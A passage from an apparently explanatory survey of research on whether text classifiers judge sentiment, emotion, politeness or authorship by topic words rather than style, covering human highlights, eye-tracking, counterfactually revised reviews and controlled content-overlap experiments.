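| | thanks | so | much | for | the | lovely | baseball | cards | Correlation with readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
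| Classifier A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Classifier B | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.93 |

Classifier A relies mainly on "so much", an emphatic phrase that readers did not highlight, and gives no weight to the topic. Its word weights correlate negatively with the readers' highlights. Classifier B gives a fifth of its weight to the topic word "baseball", yet its correlation is 0.93. The correlation doesn't show which classifier relies on topic, so a researcher has to look at the words themselves.

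The claim about topic words therefore depends on short lists of top words. Hayati and colleagues marked three of the fifteen BERT-only words in the table, "scenes", "movies" and "baseball", as content words. They did not mark "documentary" or "performances", a word about films that people highlighted for joy and BERT did not. They also didn't count how many topic words appear further down the rankings.

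The appendix covers all eight styles, and topic words are more common in some of the BERT-only lists than in others. Six of the nine BERT-only words for joy concern films, sport or their followers ("movies", "documentary", "baseball", "audience", "scenes" and "fan"). The list for disgust includes "business", "church" and "exam". The list for sadness has hardly any topic words and contains words such as "smashed", "often" and "clumsy". People highlighted topic words too, including "friday" for positive sentiment, "war" for fear, and "jail" and "flight" for sadness. Some of these choices are sensible, since news about jail, for example, is often sad.

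The instructions probably influenced what people highlighted. Workers saw examples in which the right answer was "delicious" for "This cake is delicious" and "boring" for "The movie is boring". They also had to pass a practice round with an equally obvious sentence. This taught them to choose the evaluative word and leave out the subject of the sentence. That was a reasonable way to define the task, but it made people less likely to highlight "movie" or "baseball".

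People can judge a word differently on its own than in a sentence. The StyLEx paper compares the words people highlighted with a published dictionary of the emotions that words evoke. The dictionary lists "football" under both positive sentiment and joy, so people who consider the word on its own may connect sport with joy, even if people who read a whole sentence don't think "baseball" makes it joyful.

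Hayati and colleagues suggest three reasons for the low correlations: noisy scores for rare words, BERT's use of context where people pick the most obvious words, and real differences of opinion about style. They do not claim that BERT is wrong and people are right, "only that they are different".

Sundararajan and colleagues had already met the same difficulty with images. One way to evaluate an attribution method is to have people draw a box around an object and measure how much of the credit falls inside it. But a model may recognize a cabbage butterfly partly from the leaf it sits on, so credit outside the box isn't necessarily an error in the method. They found no practical test that could distinguish a flaw in the model from a flaw in the attribution method. A high score for "baseball" could likewise come from a flaw in either, and swapping the word for "chess" would test whether the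 model is flawed.

### Training a classifier on the highlights

If a classifier gives weight to the wrong words, one remedy is to teach it which words people consider relevant. StyLEx does this with the Hummingbird highlights. It adds a small component to BERT that predicts, for each word, whether a person would highlight it. These predictions are then combined with BERT's own representation of the text to produce the style label. Training minimizes two errors together:

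*L* = *L*(style) + *λ* × *L*(words)

The weight *λ* was 0.05, so the style label mattered much more than the highlights.

Five hundred texts are too few to train such a system well. Hayati and colleagues therefore trained a first version on the highlights, used it to mark likely style words in the much larger original datasets, and trained the final version on both the human highlights and the machine-made marks.

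The effect on accuracy was small. The researchers measured it by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of flagged texts that have the style with the share of texts with the style that the classifier flags. On new texts from the original sources, StyLEx and an ordinary BERT classifier scored within half a point of each other on every style except politeness, where StyLEx scored about two points lower.

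Texts from other sources are a better test, because links between topic and style may not carry over. The largest gain was for politeness in emails from the energy company Enron, where F1 rose from 71.5 to 74.2. The researchers suggest that the original politeness data contained many spurious content words. The paper states that StyLEx did better than BERT on every style in texts from other sources, but its results table shows F1 for joy falling from 75.2 to 74.3. F1 for the other six styles changed by less than one point.

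The gain for politeness also disappeared when the researchers built StyLEx on other language models:

| Underlying model | F1 on Enron emails, ordinary classifier | F1 with StyLEx |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| RoBERTa | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| XLNet | 68.8 | 67.3 |
| T5 | 70.8 | 68.1 |

Training on highlights helped only one of these four models. Either dependence on topic did little to hurt the other three on emails, or training on highlights did not fix it.

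The explanations changed much more than the accuracy did. On held-out texts, StyLEx's word scores had an average correlation of 0.44 with the human scores, compared with 0.04 for integrated gradients applied to BERT. The comparison favors StyLEx because it was trained to predict highlights and integrated gradients was not. Judges also saw both explanations for 160 sentences, and the majority found StyLEx's easier to understand in 72.5% of cases.

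The researchers also trained a new BERT classifier on only the top-scoring words from each text. For joy, the F1 score was 83.2 with StyLEx's words and 45.5 with those from integrated gradients. StyLEx's words led to higher scores for every style on the original sources. On the Enron emails, however, its politeness words led to a score of only 8.2, compared with 52.9 for integrated gradients. StyLEx itself scored 74.2 on those emails, which suggests that it relied on much more than the words it highlighted.

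Learning from highlights also introduced a mistake that the ordinary BERT classifier avoided. StyLEx labelled the message "please put them all back are you on dsl" polite because of "please". The dataset's label was impolite, although the message's original score was close to neutral. A system that learns to rely on the most obvious tone markers can misclassify a sentence when the rest of it suggests the opposite tone.

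### Attention and eye movements

People highlight words deliberately, but they may not know which words influenced them. Some researchers have instead recorded where people look as they read and compared this with a transformer's attention weights. Each layer of a transformer computes these weights, which determine how much each word's representation takes from every other word.

Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, used eye-tracking records of 12 native English speakers who judged the sentiment of 400 sentences from film reviews. They compared the total time readers spent on each word with several measures of importance. One was attention flow, which follows the weights through all the layers instead of reading them from the last one. Another was the E-Z Reader, a model of eye movements from psychology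 that has no training in sentiment. The correlations compare the rankings of words within sentences:

| Measure of a word's importance | Correlation with reading time |
|---|---|
| E-Z Reader | 0.67 |
| How rare the word is in English | 0.64 |
| BERT, attention flow, before training on sentiment | 0.63 |
| BERT, attention flow, after training on sentiment | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 |
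| Small convolutional network, relevance scores | 0.26 |
| BERT, attention in the last layer | 0.11 |

The correlation of 0.63 is not comparable to Hummingbird's 0.29, because the match between BERT and the readers here has little to do with judging sentiment. Readers spend longer on rare words whatever the task, and a simple measure of word rarity matches their reading times as well as BERT does. Training BERT on sentiment did not change how well it matched the readers.

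A second experiment supports this reading. Brandl and colleagues gave a BERT sentiment classifier each sentence a few words at a time, starting with the most important words under each measure, and recorded how quickly its output approached the right label. Adding the rarest words first worked worse than adding words at random, even though rarity closely matched reading time. The small networks trained only on the task, including the convolutional one, gave the most effective order. The convolutional network tended to put adjectives first, while the other measures, including human reading time, tended to put nouns first. Readers may look longer at nouns just because they need more time to take them in, so long looks don't show that readers judge a review by its subject.

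*Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) compared the words ranked highest by a model's attention with those ranked highest by eye-tracking of readers, using two collections of sentiment texts. Among the top four words from each ranking, about 50% matched in one collection and about 40% in the other. Both figures are better than chance, but eye movements reflect the effort of reading as well as the evidence for a judgment, so they are a poor standard for deciding whether a classifier relies on topic.

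### Words chosen by larger language models

Researchers have to compute scores to find out which words BERT used, but they can ask a model that follows instructions to list them. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four open models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) to classify film reviews and then list the words that supported the answer. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Each classified about 98% of one set of 263 English sentences correctly. An average of eight people per sentence had also marked the relevant words in this set.

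The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of words on which two selections agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected for random selections of the same size. Suppose a person and a model each choose 3 words from an 18-word sentence, and 2 are the same. They agree on 16 of the 18 words, counting those that neither chose, so *p*ₒ is 0.89. *p*ₑ is 0.72, so *κ* is 0.6. If only one word is the same, *κ* is 0.2.

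Agreement between the models and people was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English reviews, but some results for Danish and Italian translations were just over 0.3. Brandl and Eberle found no meaningful difference between the words that people and models chose most often. The choices were spread evenly over nouns, adjectives and adverbs, with no sign of a list of topic words like "movies", "documentary" and "baseball".

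That is weaker evidence of improvement since BERT than it seems, because a model that can imitate human judgments may name the words a person would name, whatever determined its answer. The reviews come from a well-known public dataset that was probably in the models' training data, and Brandl and Eberle can't rule out that the human highlights were there too. They found that hiding the words a model had named usually reduced its confidence at least as much as hiding the words people had chosen, so the named words had some effect on its answers.

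They also applied gradient-based attribution methods, relatives of integrated gradients, to the same models. These methods often gave the highest scores to formatting symbols, such as the marker for the start of a text, which provide no evidence about a review. Whether the explanations resembled human highlights therefore depended on the method used to produce them. Some of the gap between people and BERT in Hummingbird may likewise come from the attribution method.

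Emotion models can differ from people in the opposite direction, by giving too little weight to content. For *Language Models (Mostly) Do Not Consider Emotion Triggers When Predicting Emotion*, Singh, Caragea and Li (2023) had experts mark the events and situations that caused the emotion in 900 social media posts. These triggers are part of what a post is about, but they were largely not the features that mattered most to the models. A fair standard for emotion therefore has to distinguish an exam that made someone afraid from one that is merely mentioned.

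Models and people can disagree about how function words affect politeness. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts assessed a language model's ratings of statements about why a text was polite. They agreed with the model about "please" and "thank you" but disagreed more about "I think", "maybe" and "could you", which the model tended to treat as polite even where the experts thought they made little difference. The model also gave full marks to the statement that "we" conveyed solidarity, while the experts gave it only partial credit because "we" meant an institution in that text.

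## Editing reviews so that only the sentiment changes

Researchers can test a classifier by reversing a text's tone, keeping its topic, and checking whether the classifier's answer changes too. This is more direct than comparing the model's important words with the words people highlight, which can't show what the model would have done with a different text. Kaushik and colleagues ran this test on film reviews, using what researchers now call counterfactual revision, which changes only as much of a text as is needed to change its correct label.

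### The film-review experiment

The researchers drew 2,500 reviews, half of them positive, from a public collection of IMDb film reviews. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk 65 cents per revision to reverse a review's sentiment while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Two workers revised each review, and the researchers kept one of the two versions at random. They rejected about 2% of the revisions and dropped 60 reviews that had no acceptable version, which left 2,440 pairs.

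One negative review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. A worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8, which made the review positive but kept it about a sports movie. Some edits were less obvious. One worker put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks to make the praise sarcastic, and another changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic".

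The researchers trained several classifiers on 1,707 of the original reviews and tested them on another 488, in both original and revised form. The linear SVM (support vector machine) gives each word a weight and adds them up. The Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that reads the text in both directions and, unlike BERT, is not pretrained. ELMo is a pretrained network slightly older than BERT. Random guessing would be right half the time.

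| Classifier | Trained on originals, tested on originals | Trained on originals, tested on revisions | Trained on both, tested on originals | Trained on both, tested on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 80.0% | 51.0% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% | 81.5% | 92.0% |
| ELMo | 81.9% | 66.7% | 85.0% | 92.0% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The SVM did no better than chance on reviews edited to change the sentiment but not the subject. Training it on both the original and the revised reviews fixed most of this problem. The combined set is twice as large, but size explains little of the gain. An SVM trained on the same number of reviews, all originals, classified only 54.3% of the revisions correctly, and one trained on 19,000 originals reached only 60.9%.

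Topic explains only part of the gap. An SVM trained only on revisions had the opposite problem, scoring 91.2% on revisions and 58.3% on originals. Every classifier trained on both sets did better on the revisions, so the workers may have used plainer evaluative words than the original reviewers. BERT also learned to tell originals from revisions with 77.3% accuracy. The revisions are therefore a slightly different kind of text, and that alone may lower a classifier's accuracy on them.

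### The words that misled the SVM

An SVM's weights are easy to inspect. Kaushik and colleagues listed 24 seemingly irrelevant words to which linear models gave high weights:

| | Content words | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted praise | romantic, especially, life, works, lives, gives | will, my, has, both, it, its |
| Predicted criticism | horror, own, jesus, even, instead, minutes, effort, script, seems | cannot, your, something |

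Some of the 24 misleading cues, such as "romantic" and "horror", are topic words because they name genres. But nine are function words, and eight of those are pronouns or auxiliary verbs, the two groups that Mosteller and Wallace had warned against. Deleting every topic word would therefore leave misleading cues such as "my" and "your" in place.

Some of these words may be less irrelevant than they look. "My" could predict praise because people write "one of my favourites", and "your" could predict criticism because they write "don't waste your time". An SVM that counts single words would then be picking up part of a phrase that expresses tone.

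Combining the original reviews with their revisions removes the link between genre and sentiment, because editors have no reason to change "horror". In the 1,000 imaginary reviews used earlier to explain training, "horror" occurs in 70 negative reviews and 30 positive ones. The revisions add 70 positive and 30 negative reviews with the word, so it occurs in 100 of each and provides no information about the label. "Dreadful" occurs in nine negative reviews and one positive one. Editors replace it in the negative reviews, and in the positive one, which calls the film "far from dreadful", they delete "far from". The word then occurs in ten negative reviews and one positive one across the combined set, so it is still good evidence of a negative review.

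The researchers also trained classifiers on original reviews from which they had cut every span that an editor changed. In the editors' judgment, the remaining text was compatible with either sentiment. On ordinary reviews, the SVM was right 57.8% of the time, a simple word-counting method called naive Bayes 59.1%, and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%. With 488 test reviews, chance alone would rarely produce a score above 55%, so the remaining words predicted sentiment slightly. ELMo scored 50.3% and BERT 49.2%, which is no better than guessing.

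### Why BERT lost less accuracy

BERT's accuracy fell by 5 percentage points on the revised reviews, compared with 24 for the Bi-LSTM and 29 for the SVM. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that pretraining exposed BERT to a wider range of text, in which the misleading patterns may not have held.

A follow-up, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, provides another possible reason. It analyses a linear model in which genre and tone have a common cause but only tone determines the label. In a simple case, the shared cause and the independent variation in tone and genre all have variance 1, and one unit of tone changes the label by *a*. The classifier reads tone with an error of variance *s*. The best-fitting weights are then

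weight on tone = 3*a* / (3 + 2*s*)

weight on genre = *as* / (3 + 2*s*)

A classifier that reads tone perfectly (*s* = 0) gives genre no weight. With *s* = 1, the weights are 0.6*a* for tone and 0.2*a* for genre. With *s* = 6, they are 0.2*a* and 0.4*a*, so genre counts for twice as much as tone. The researchers argue that a network with an imperfect representation of language resembles a classifier that reads tone with errors. If so, BERT may rely less on genre because it is better at recognizing sarcasm, negation and faint praise.

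This result should make us more cautious about claims that pretrained models classify sentiment by topic. Some topic words had high importance scores for BERT in the Hummingbird study, but here topic and all other leftover cues together lowered its accuracy by at most a few points. Ravuru and Srivastava also found no shortcuts in their word-removal test on film reviews, and they report that retraining to remove suspected shortcuts did not help.

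Whether pretraining protects a model depends on the model and the task. ELMo was also pretrained, but it lost 15 points. BERT's own accuracy fell from 72.2% to 39.7% on the sentence pairs of SNLI when workers had revised the first sentence to change the correct label. Accuracy also doesn't measure effects too small to change a model's answer. If the word "horror" lowered BERT's probability of praise from 95% to 70%, its answer would stay the same. Swapping "horror" for "comedy" and comparing the probabilities would reveal the effect.

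### Comparing matched sentences

Paying people to edit thousands of reviews is expensive. Wang and Culotta looked instead for pairs of existing sentences that were nearly the same apart from one word. Their method first trains a simple classifier and picks out the words with the largest weights. For each sentence *s* that contains such a word *w*, it removes *w* and searches the data for the sentence *s*\* whose context is most similar. The context is the five words on either side, and BERT's embeddings supply the measure of similarity. With a label *y* of 1 for positive and −1 for negative, the estimated effect of the word over *N* sentences is

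*τ*(*w*) = (1/*N*) Σ (*y*ₛ − *y*ₛ\*)

The phrase "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive review, matched "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one, so the pair adds 2 to the sum for "refreshing". "Under the direction of spielberg" matched "under the direction of kevin", and both sentences were positive, so the pair adds 0 for "spielberg". A word with an average near zero is probably spurious, because matched sentences without it tend to have the same label.

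Many sentences have no close match, which makes the average unreliable. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier to sort words into genuine and spurious, using the average and measures of match quality. People labelled about 110 to 260 words in each dataset as examples. The researchers scored the classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random spurious word as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

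| Dataset | AUC, trained on words from the same dataset | AUC, trained on words from a related dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle book reviews | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 0.686 | 0.744 |

These scores are moderate, but the words were hard cases because all of them strongly predicted a label. The method correctly flagged "spielberg", "russian" and "cinema". Many of its mistakes were on words too rare to have good matches.

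Removing the flagged words from the sentiment classifier had opposite effects on two groups of sentences. Where the spurious word suggested the wrong sentiment, as in praise for a film with Steven Seagal, the classifier's AUC rose by up to 0.2 for film reviews and 0.3 for book reviews. Where the word suggested the right sentiment, AUC fell by about 0.2. The second group was larger, so the overall score gradually declined, and a developer who looked only at that score would have kept "seagal".

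### Writing revisions automatically

Wang and Culotta then used matched sentences to produce revisions without human editors in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020). They looked for words whose closest match had the opposite label and a similarity above 0.95. For film reviews, they found 32 words, and people judged 27 of them to be genuine signs of sentiment. A program then replaced each such word with an antonym and reversed the label. For instance, it turned "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" into a positive example by replacing "boring" with "interesting".

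Training on the original reviews and their automatic revisions together weakened the misleading words and strengthened the tone markers. The weight of "free", which had been a strong sign of a bad book review, went from −1.41 to −0.92, so the word kept much of its influence. "Movie" had counted against a film because reviewers who wrote "film" tended to give higher ratings than those who wrote "movie". Its weight went from −0.24 to 0.03. The weight of the tone marker "terrible" went from −1.28 to −2.34.

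The researchers tested a simple linear classifier on the human revisions from the film-review experiment:

| Revisions added to the training data | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on human revisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Automatic, with words found by matching | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Automatic, with 282 words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% |
| Written by people | 81.8% | 86.9% |

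Training on reviews revised automatically with a list of 282 words gave nearly the same accuracy on revised reviews as training on 1,707 reviews rewritten by people, and most of the gain came from the first hundred words. But the automatic revisions lowered accuracy on the original reviews by at least four points. Wang and Culotta attribute the loss to the weakening of spurious cues that still work on the originals. Clumsy substitutions may also have contributed, since the human revisions weakened the same cues without a comparable loss.

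### Do revised texts make better training data?

Critics have questioned whether training on revisions makes models more robust in general, or only better at handling revisions. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on 8,300 sentence pairs, most of them revised, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The model trained on revisions did no better on pairs from other sources, and it did worse when the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" was added to pairs. Revised pairs repeat much of the text they come from, and the revised set had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary one. Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to collect revisions for training if editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, but they still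 recommend revisions for testing.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how training on revisions could harm a classifier. Any cue that editors leave alone appears under both labels and so stops predicting either. This is the intended effect for a word like "horror", but it also happens to genuine cues that no editor changed. If editors always swapped adjectives but left "I checked my watch twice" in place, the classifier would learn to ignore that remark, even though it is good evidence of boredom. Joshi and He analyse this effect in a linear model. When the spurious cues are as strong overall as the genuine ones, training on revisions increases the model's error if the edited cues make up less than about 77% of the total squared strength of the genuine cues.

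Their experiments on sentence pairs show the same problem. A RoBERTa model trained on edits that only inserted words classified 79.3% of new insertions correctly, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary data. On edits that replaced words, its accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 75.2% for the other model. Training on more kinds of edit, with the same total number of examples, improved results on a different dataset.

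The film-review data somewhat supports this worry. When two editors revised the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter on average. Both editors reversed the sentiment, so each probably left some evidence that the other removed.

The two critical papers did not test sentiment, where results are more favourable. In their follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues compared training on a mixture of 3,400 originals and revisions with training on 3,400 originals alone. BERT trained on the mixture did better on Amazon reviews (83.3% against 80.0%), Yelp reviews (86.6% against 84.3%) and tweets (82.8% against 72.6%). The three simpler classifiers also improved on all three sources. Film reviews are longer than SNLI sentences and usually need several different kinds of edits, so revisions may cover more of the genuine cues, as Joshi and He would recommend.

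In the follow-up, the researchers also tested whether editors had found the words that matter by replacing either the edited or the unedited words in the training reviews with random ones. Replacing all the edited words lowered an SVM's accuracy by about 11 points on IMDb and 29 on Yelp. Replacing all the unedited words lowered it by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp, as one would expect if the SVM had learned associations from those words that held only for film reviews. BERT's results fit this explanation less well. Its accuracy on Yelp fell by 31.4 points when the researchers replaced the edited words, but it also fell by 13.6 when they replaced the unedited ones, probably because BERT relies on those words to interpret the sentence.

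In the follow-up, four automatic systems for reversing sentiment produced worse training data than people did. But human editors may not be necessary. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), which lets a language model make looser changes than a minimal edit, reports better results than the human revisions on most sentiment tests from other sources. Training on human revisions still worked better when the test was other human revisions, perhaps because the two sets resemble each other. Larger language models now write such examples from instructions. One method tested in *iFlip* (2026) directs the model to the 25% of words with the highest importance scores. It is hard to predict how useful the generated examples will be. In *Truth or Twist?* (2025), examples written by the model Qwen2.5-7B were the most useful for training BERT on sentiment and the least useful for SNLI.

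### Larger models as editors and judges

A language model can also edit a text to change its own verdict on it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to classify a film review, make a minimal edit that should reverse their answer, and then classify the edited version. If the answer changed, the edit had affected something the model used.

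The researchers also measured the share of edits that fell on words people had highlighted as evidence. If a model edits the sports-movie review by changing "worst", the star rating and "sports", and people had highlighted only the first two, it scores 2/3. Larger models did better on both measures. Across film reviews and sentence pairs, each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that reversed the model's answer, and size had a correlation of 0.78 with the share that fell on highlighted evidence.

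Larger models thus seem to judge reviews more by the evidence people would cite. The test would not detect a model that also relied on genre, because changing the tone markers alone could reverse its answer. When the researchers asked the models to name the key words before editing, the edits better matched the words people had highlighted but reversed the models' answers less often, so the explanations became more plausible but less faithful.

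Topic can still affect the sentiment scores of a 2026 model. Suslov and Hashimoto (2026), in *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model*, had Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, rate 10,889 sentences from novels on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 10 (strongly positive). They noticed that it tended to rate sentences about violence, death or crime too low, even where the story made the event welcome or gave it a contrasting mood. They don't report how often this happened. These low ratings are not always clear mistakes, because a death is usually bad news and a reader who saw only one sentence might also miss that the dead man was the villain. Suslov and Hashimoto used the ratings to train smaller BERT models, and they warn that the training data may carry the same bias.

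## Experiments that control how topic and style are linked

The revised film reviews were a slightly different kind of text from the originals, which weakened them as a test. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving every text unchanged and choosing which texts to use for training and which for testing. If they know how strongly topic predicts the label in each set, they can calculate what a classifier that relied on topic alone would score and compare that with the actual classifier's score.

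### Measuring how much the content gives away

Liu and colleagues, whose work on Bible translations came up earlier as evidence about pretraining, found a way to set the strength of this link exactly. In their experiment the style label is the translation a text comes from, and the content is the passage it translates. They define content overlap as

α = 1 − *I*(*C*; *S*) / *H*(*S*)

where *C* is the passage, *S* the translation, *H*(*S*) the uncertainty about the translation, and *I*(*C*; *S*) the mutual information, or how much of that uncertainty the passage removes.

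For example, two translations might contain 50 passages each, with 20 passages appearing in both. The two labels are equally common, so *H*(*S*) is 1 bit. Of the 100 texts, 60 (30 from each translation) come from passages that only one translation covers, so the passage determines the label. The other 40 come from shared passages, where knowing the passage leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 bits, so the content provides 0.6 bits of information about the label and α is 0.4.

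With *k* translations, the same steps give

*H*(*S*) = log₂ *k*

*H*(*S* | *C*) = α log₂ *k*

*I*(*C*; *S*) = (1 − α) log₂ *k*

Dividing the last line by the first cancels log₂ *k*, so α means the same thing for any number of translations. With five translations and α = 0.4, the content provides 1.39 of the 2.32 bits, again 60%.

### Training at one overlap and testing at another

Liu and colleagues cut each translation into passages of five consecutive verses. They left out translations that were too easy to recognize, such as very archaic or simplified ones, and near-copies of other translations. They then fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa at six levels of overlap and tested each resulting classifier at all six. The table gives the accuracy for two translations, the American Standard Version and the Darby Bible, averaged over three training runs:

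| | Tested at α = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at α = 0 | 94.9% | 82.2% | 63.8% | 56.2% | 55.1% | 55.3% |
| Trained at α = 0.2 | 88.5% | 94.7% | 81.5% | 67.0% | 64.6% | 65.4% |
| Trained at α = 0.4 | 84.2% | 89.9% | 91.5% | 82.8% | 74.4% | 75.5% |
| Trained at α = 0.6 | 84.8% | 86.2% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Trained at α = 0.8 | 85.6% | 86.0% | 85.3% | 85.9% | 87.8% | 86.7% |
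| Trained at α = 1 | 87.4% | 88.3% | 88.6% | 88.0% | 85.9% | 86.7% |

The classifier trained at α = 0 was right 94.9% of the time when content still indicated the translation. Its accuracy fell to 55.3% when both translations covered the same passages, where guessing would score 50%. The classifier trained at α = 1 scored between 85.9% and 88.6% on every test. Testing each classifier only on data like its own training data would have favored the α = 0 classifier.

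The last column compares all six classifiers on the same test. Sharing a fifth of the passages in training raised accuracy from 55.3% to 65.4%. Sharing four fifths raised it to 86.7%, as high as when all of them were shared.

The classifiers trained at α = 0 looked better relative to chance with more translations. With five, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 52.1%, but guessing would score only 20%, so this classifier had learned a good deal about style as well as content.

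To sum up the whole table, Liu and colleagues compute a higher-overlap advantage. For two levels of overlap, αᵢ < αⱼ, it is

Δ(αᵢ, αⱼ) = accuracy(trained at αⱼ, tested at αᵢ) − accuracy(trained at αᵢ, tested at αⱼ)

This difference was 32.1 points (87.4 − 55.3) for α = 0 and α = 1. The average over all pairs of levels was 15.4 points with two translations and 8.5 to 12.7 points with three to five. About nine in ten of the differences were positive.

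The two accuracies in the formula come from different test sets, and one set could be easier than the other. In the bottom row of the table, the classifier trained at α = 1 scored about the same on every test set, which suggests that any difference in difficulty matters little. The published significance tests understate the uncertainty because they treat 45 differences as separate observations, although those differences come from only 18 trained classifiers.

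### Which content the classifier could use

The researchers put 80% of the passages in the training set, 10% in a validation set and 10% in the test set, with no passage in more than one set. They then built the overlap separately within each set. Because of this split, a classifier can't score well at α = 0 by memorizing which passages belong to which translation.

Content still helped on new passages. The classifier trained and tested at α = 0 scored 94.9%, eight points more than the one trained and tested at α = 1, which could use only style. The likely reason is that Liu and colleagues assigned exclusive passages "sequentially", as they state in the appendix. If that means in biblical order, then at α = 0 one translation supplied roughly the first half of the Bible and the other the second half. A classifier could learn that kings and sacrifices indicate one translation and disciples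 the other, and apply this to passages outside its training data.

The paper doesn't discuss this possibility, but its results fit it closely. If 100 passages are numbered in biblical order, a hypothetical classifier could assign passages 1 to 50 to translation A and 51 to 100 to translation B. At α = 0.4, passages 1 to 30 appear only in A, 31 to 60 appear only in B, and 20 of the rest appear in both. The classifier gets all 30 of A's exclusive passages right, but only 10 of B's. It gives both versions of each shared passage the same answer, so it gets 20 of those 40 texts right, for a total of 60 out of 100.

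| | α = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary classifier that uses only the part of the Bible | 100% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| RoBERTa trained at α = 0 | 94.9% | 82.2% | 63.8% | 56.2% | 55.1% | 55.3% |

The classifier therefore probably relied on subject matter in the ordinary sense, which makes the study more relevant to "baseball" and "horror" than a test of memorized passages would be. This also makes the middle columns harder to interpret than the last one (α = 1), where the content is simply uninformative. At α = 0.4, some of B's passages come from the part of the Bible that the classifier had learned to assign to A, so the content is both less informative and misleading.

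### How much content remains in the embedding

Besides using the cross-test to measure what a classifier does, Liu and colleagues examined what information was left inside it. Just before the classifier chooses a label, it represents the text by 256 numbers. The researchers froze the classifier and trained two linear maps, one for each translation, to reduce these to 64 numbers and bring the two versions of a passage close together. The probe succeeds if a passage's nearest neighbour in the other translation is the same passage.

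The probe succeeded more than 70% of the time on classifiers trained at α = 0 and less than 10% of the time on those trained at α = 1. The success rate fell steadily as α increased. The trend was the same on two further translations that no classifier had trained on, the English Revised Version and the World Messianic Bible.

Classifiers trained at high overlap lost this content gradually. With two translations, after 20 of the 50 passes through the data, the probe succeeded less than 20% of the time at α = 1 and still more than 80% of the time at α = 0. Broad measures of the embedding would not have shown this change, because the share of variation among texts explained by a single direction hardly moved, staying above 94% at every level of overlap.

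This kind of probe detects information that is easy to extract, but a classifier may contain such information without using it. The drop in the cross-test is the evidence that classifiers used it. The probe showed that the classifiers that did well on shared passages had discarded most of the information that identified the passage, which likely explains why they relied on it less.

Liu and colleagues tested one encoder on one kind of text, and they acknowledge both limits. The use of α elsewhere is also limited because it treats two passages as either identical or different, however similar their subjects. In an ordinary collection, every review has its own content, so α is 0 by definition, even if topic and sentiment are unrelated. To measure overlap there, a researcher would have to group the texts by topic first, and the result would depend on the grouping. In the invented film reviews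 used earlier, knowing whether a review contains "horror" removes 0.013 bits of uncertainty about sentiment, so α is 0.987 if that is all that counts as content. Dividing the reviews into narrower subjects would give a lower figure.

### Reversing the link between author and topic

At α = 1, topic gives a classifier no help. A harsher test makes topic point to the wrong answer. *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis* (Bischoff, Deckers and colleagues, 2020) uses this test on fan fiction, stories in which fans reuse the characters and setting of a published work such as *Harry Potter*. Each world is called a fandom. In training, one author writes only in fandom R and the other only in fandom S. The normal test keeps this pairing, and the swapped test reverses it.

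Most of their classifiers counted character trigrams, which are sequences of three characters. Researchers had long used them to measure style because trigrams capture word endings, punctuation and common short words. They also capture names, such as "Harry", which contains "Har", "arr" and "rry".

In the first version of the experiment, each author supplied 100,000 words of training text, all from one fandom. In the second, each author supplied 600 chunks of about 500 words from one fandom and 10 from the other.

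| Classifier | One fandom each, normal test | One fandom each, swapped test | 600 and 10 chunks, normal test | 600 and 10 chunks, swapped test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 100% | 44.6% | 100% | 51.5% |
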